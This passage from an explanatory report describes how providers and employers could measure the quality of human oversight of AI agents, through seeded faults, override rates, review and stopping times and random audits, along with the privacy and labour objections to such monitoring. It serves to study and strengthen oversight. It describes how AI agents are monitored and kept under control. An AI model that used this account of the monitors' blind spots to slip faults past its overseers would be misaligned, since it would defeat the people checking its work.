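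### What to measure at work

Between trials, a provider or employer could monitor oversight during ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues propose the first four measures in the table, and time to stop would be a natural addition.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults in live work | Overseers catch fewer of them | Staff may learn to recognise planted faults |
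| Override rate, the share of actions that overseers refuse or change | It falls | A better model also lowers it |
| Review time | It falls, or does not rise for complex actions | Practised people read faster, and anyone can wait before clicking |
| Requests for more information | They do not rise when more is at stake | People can open a page without reading it |
| Time to stop | It rises | It leaves out every fault that nobody stopped |

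The storage example shows why the override rate is hard to interpret. Overseers correctly refused 16 deletions per 1,000 jobs with the old model and 2 with the new one. If they had stayed as good at finding errors, they would have refused 2.9. Most of the fall therefore came from the better model, but a reader could not tell how much from the override rate alone.

The average time to stop a fault can fall while oversight gets worse. Suppose overseers stop five faults after 10 seconds each and five harder ones after 60 seconds each, for an average of 35 seconds. If a year later they stop the first five just as quickly but miss the harder ones, the average falls to 10 seconds.

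Seeded faults are the most direct measure, but seeding them in live work can be dangerous, which is why Spain's AI supervisory agency confines forced errors to test environments. An employer could avoid the danger if the product discards the seeded action regardless of the overseer's answer. Seeding also makes errors more common, so the detection rate for real errors could be lower than the measured rate.

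A second person can find real errors by reviewing a random sample of approved actions. This is slow if the agent is reliable. If one approved action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer has to check about 1,000 actions to find one error. But this review can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe layered oversight of an AI coaching tool that has held more than 350,000 conversations with people between therapy sessions. They argue that having a clinician review every output fails at this scale and may reduce safety. Instead, they combine preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuing evaluation by clinicians, whose findings led to changes in the tool. Three of the five authors work at Grow Therapy, a mental health care provider, so the account is closer to a company's description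 of its own practice than to an independent test.

### Privacy and labour objections

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how well people oversee an agent is also workplace surveillance. An employer could collect review times to improve the interface and later use them to decide who gets promoted. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. If staff lose pay for missing planted faults, they may refuse anything unusual, which raises the detection rate but also the number of false stops.

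Individual results are often too uncertain to justify penalties. Suppose 50 employees each face one planted fault a month and together catch 75% over a year. An employee who caught 9 out of 12 could plausibly have a true detection rate from about 43% to 95%. The group's 600 results put its rate between about 70% and 80%, even if each person's results are somewhat correlated (ρ = 0.1).

The regulator therefore needs only group figures. Employers could tell staff that planted faults exist without saying when they will appear, and agree not to use the results for pay or discipline. But group figures would not identify someone who needs a rest or more training, one of the uses Mitchell and colleagues have in mind. A compromise would be to show individual results only to the person concerned, who could learn from the faults they missed.

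Monitoring also affects the people whose information the agent handles. To check an overseer's decisions about job applicants, a second reviewer has to read the applications too. The tutor study reduced this problem by removing names, telling students that tutors would review their conversations and letting them opt out. The tutors wanted closer contact with students, but Faas and colleagues warn that this would make individual students more visible.

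If the group's detection rate falls below the certified level, the regulator should require the provider and employer to check the model, the prompts and the workload before blaming the staff. An employee who now oversees six agents instead of two may miss more errors even if they are as careful as before.
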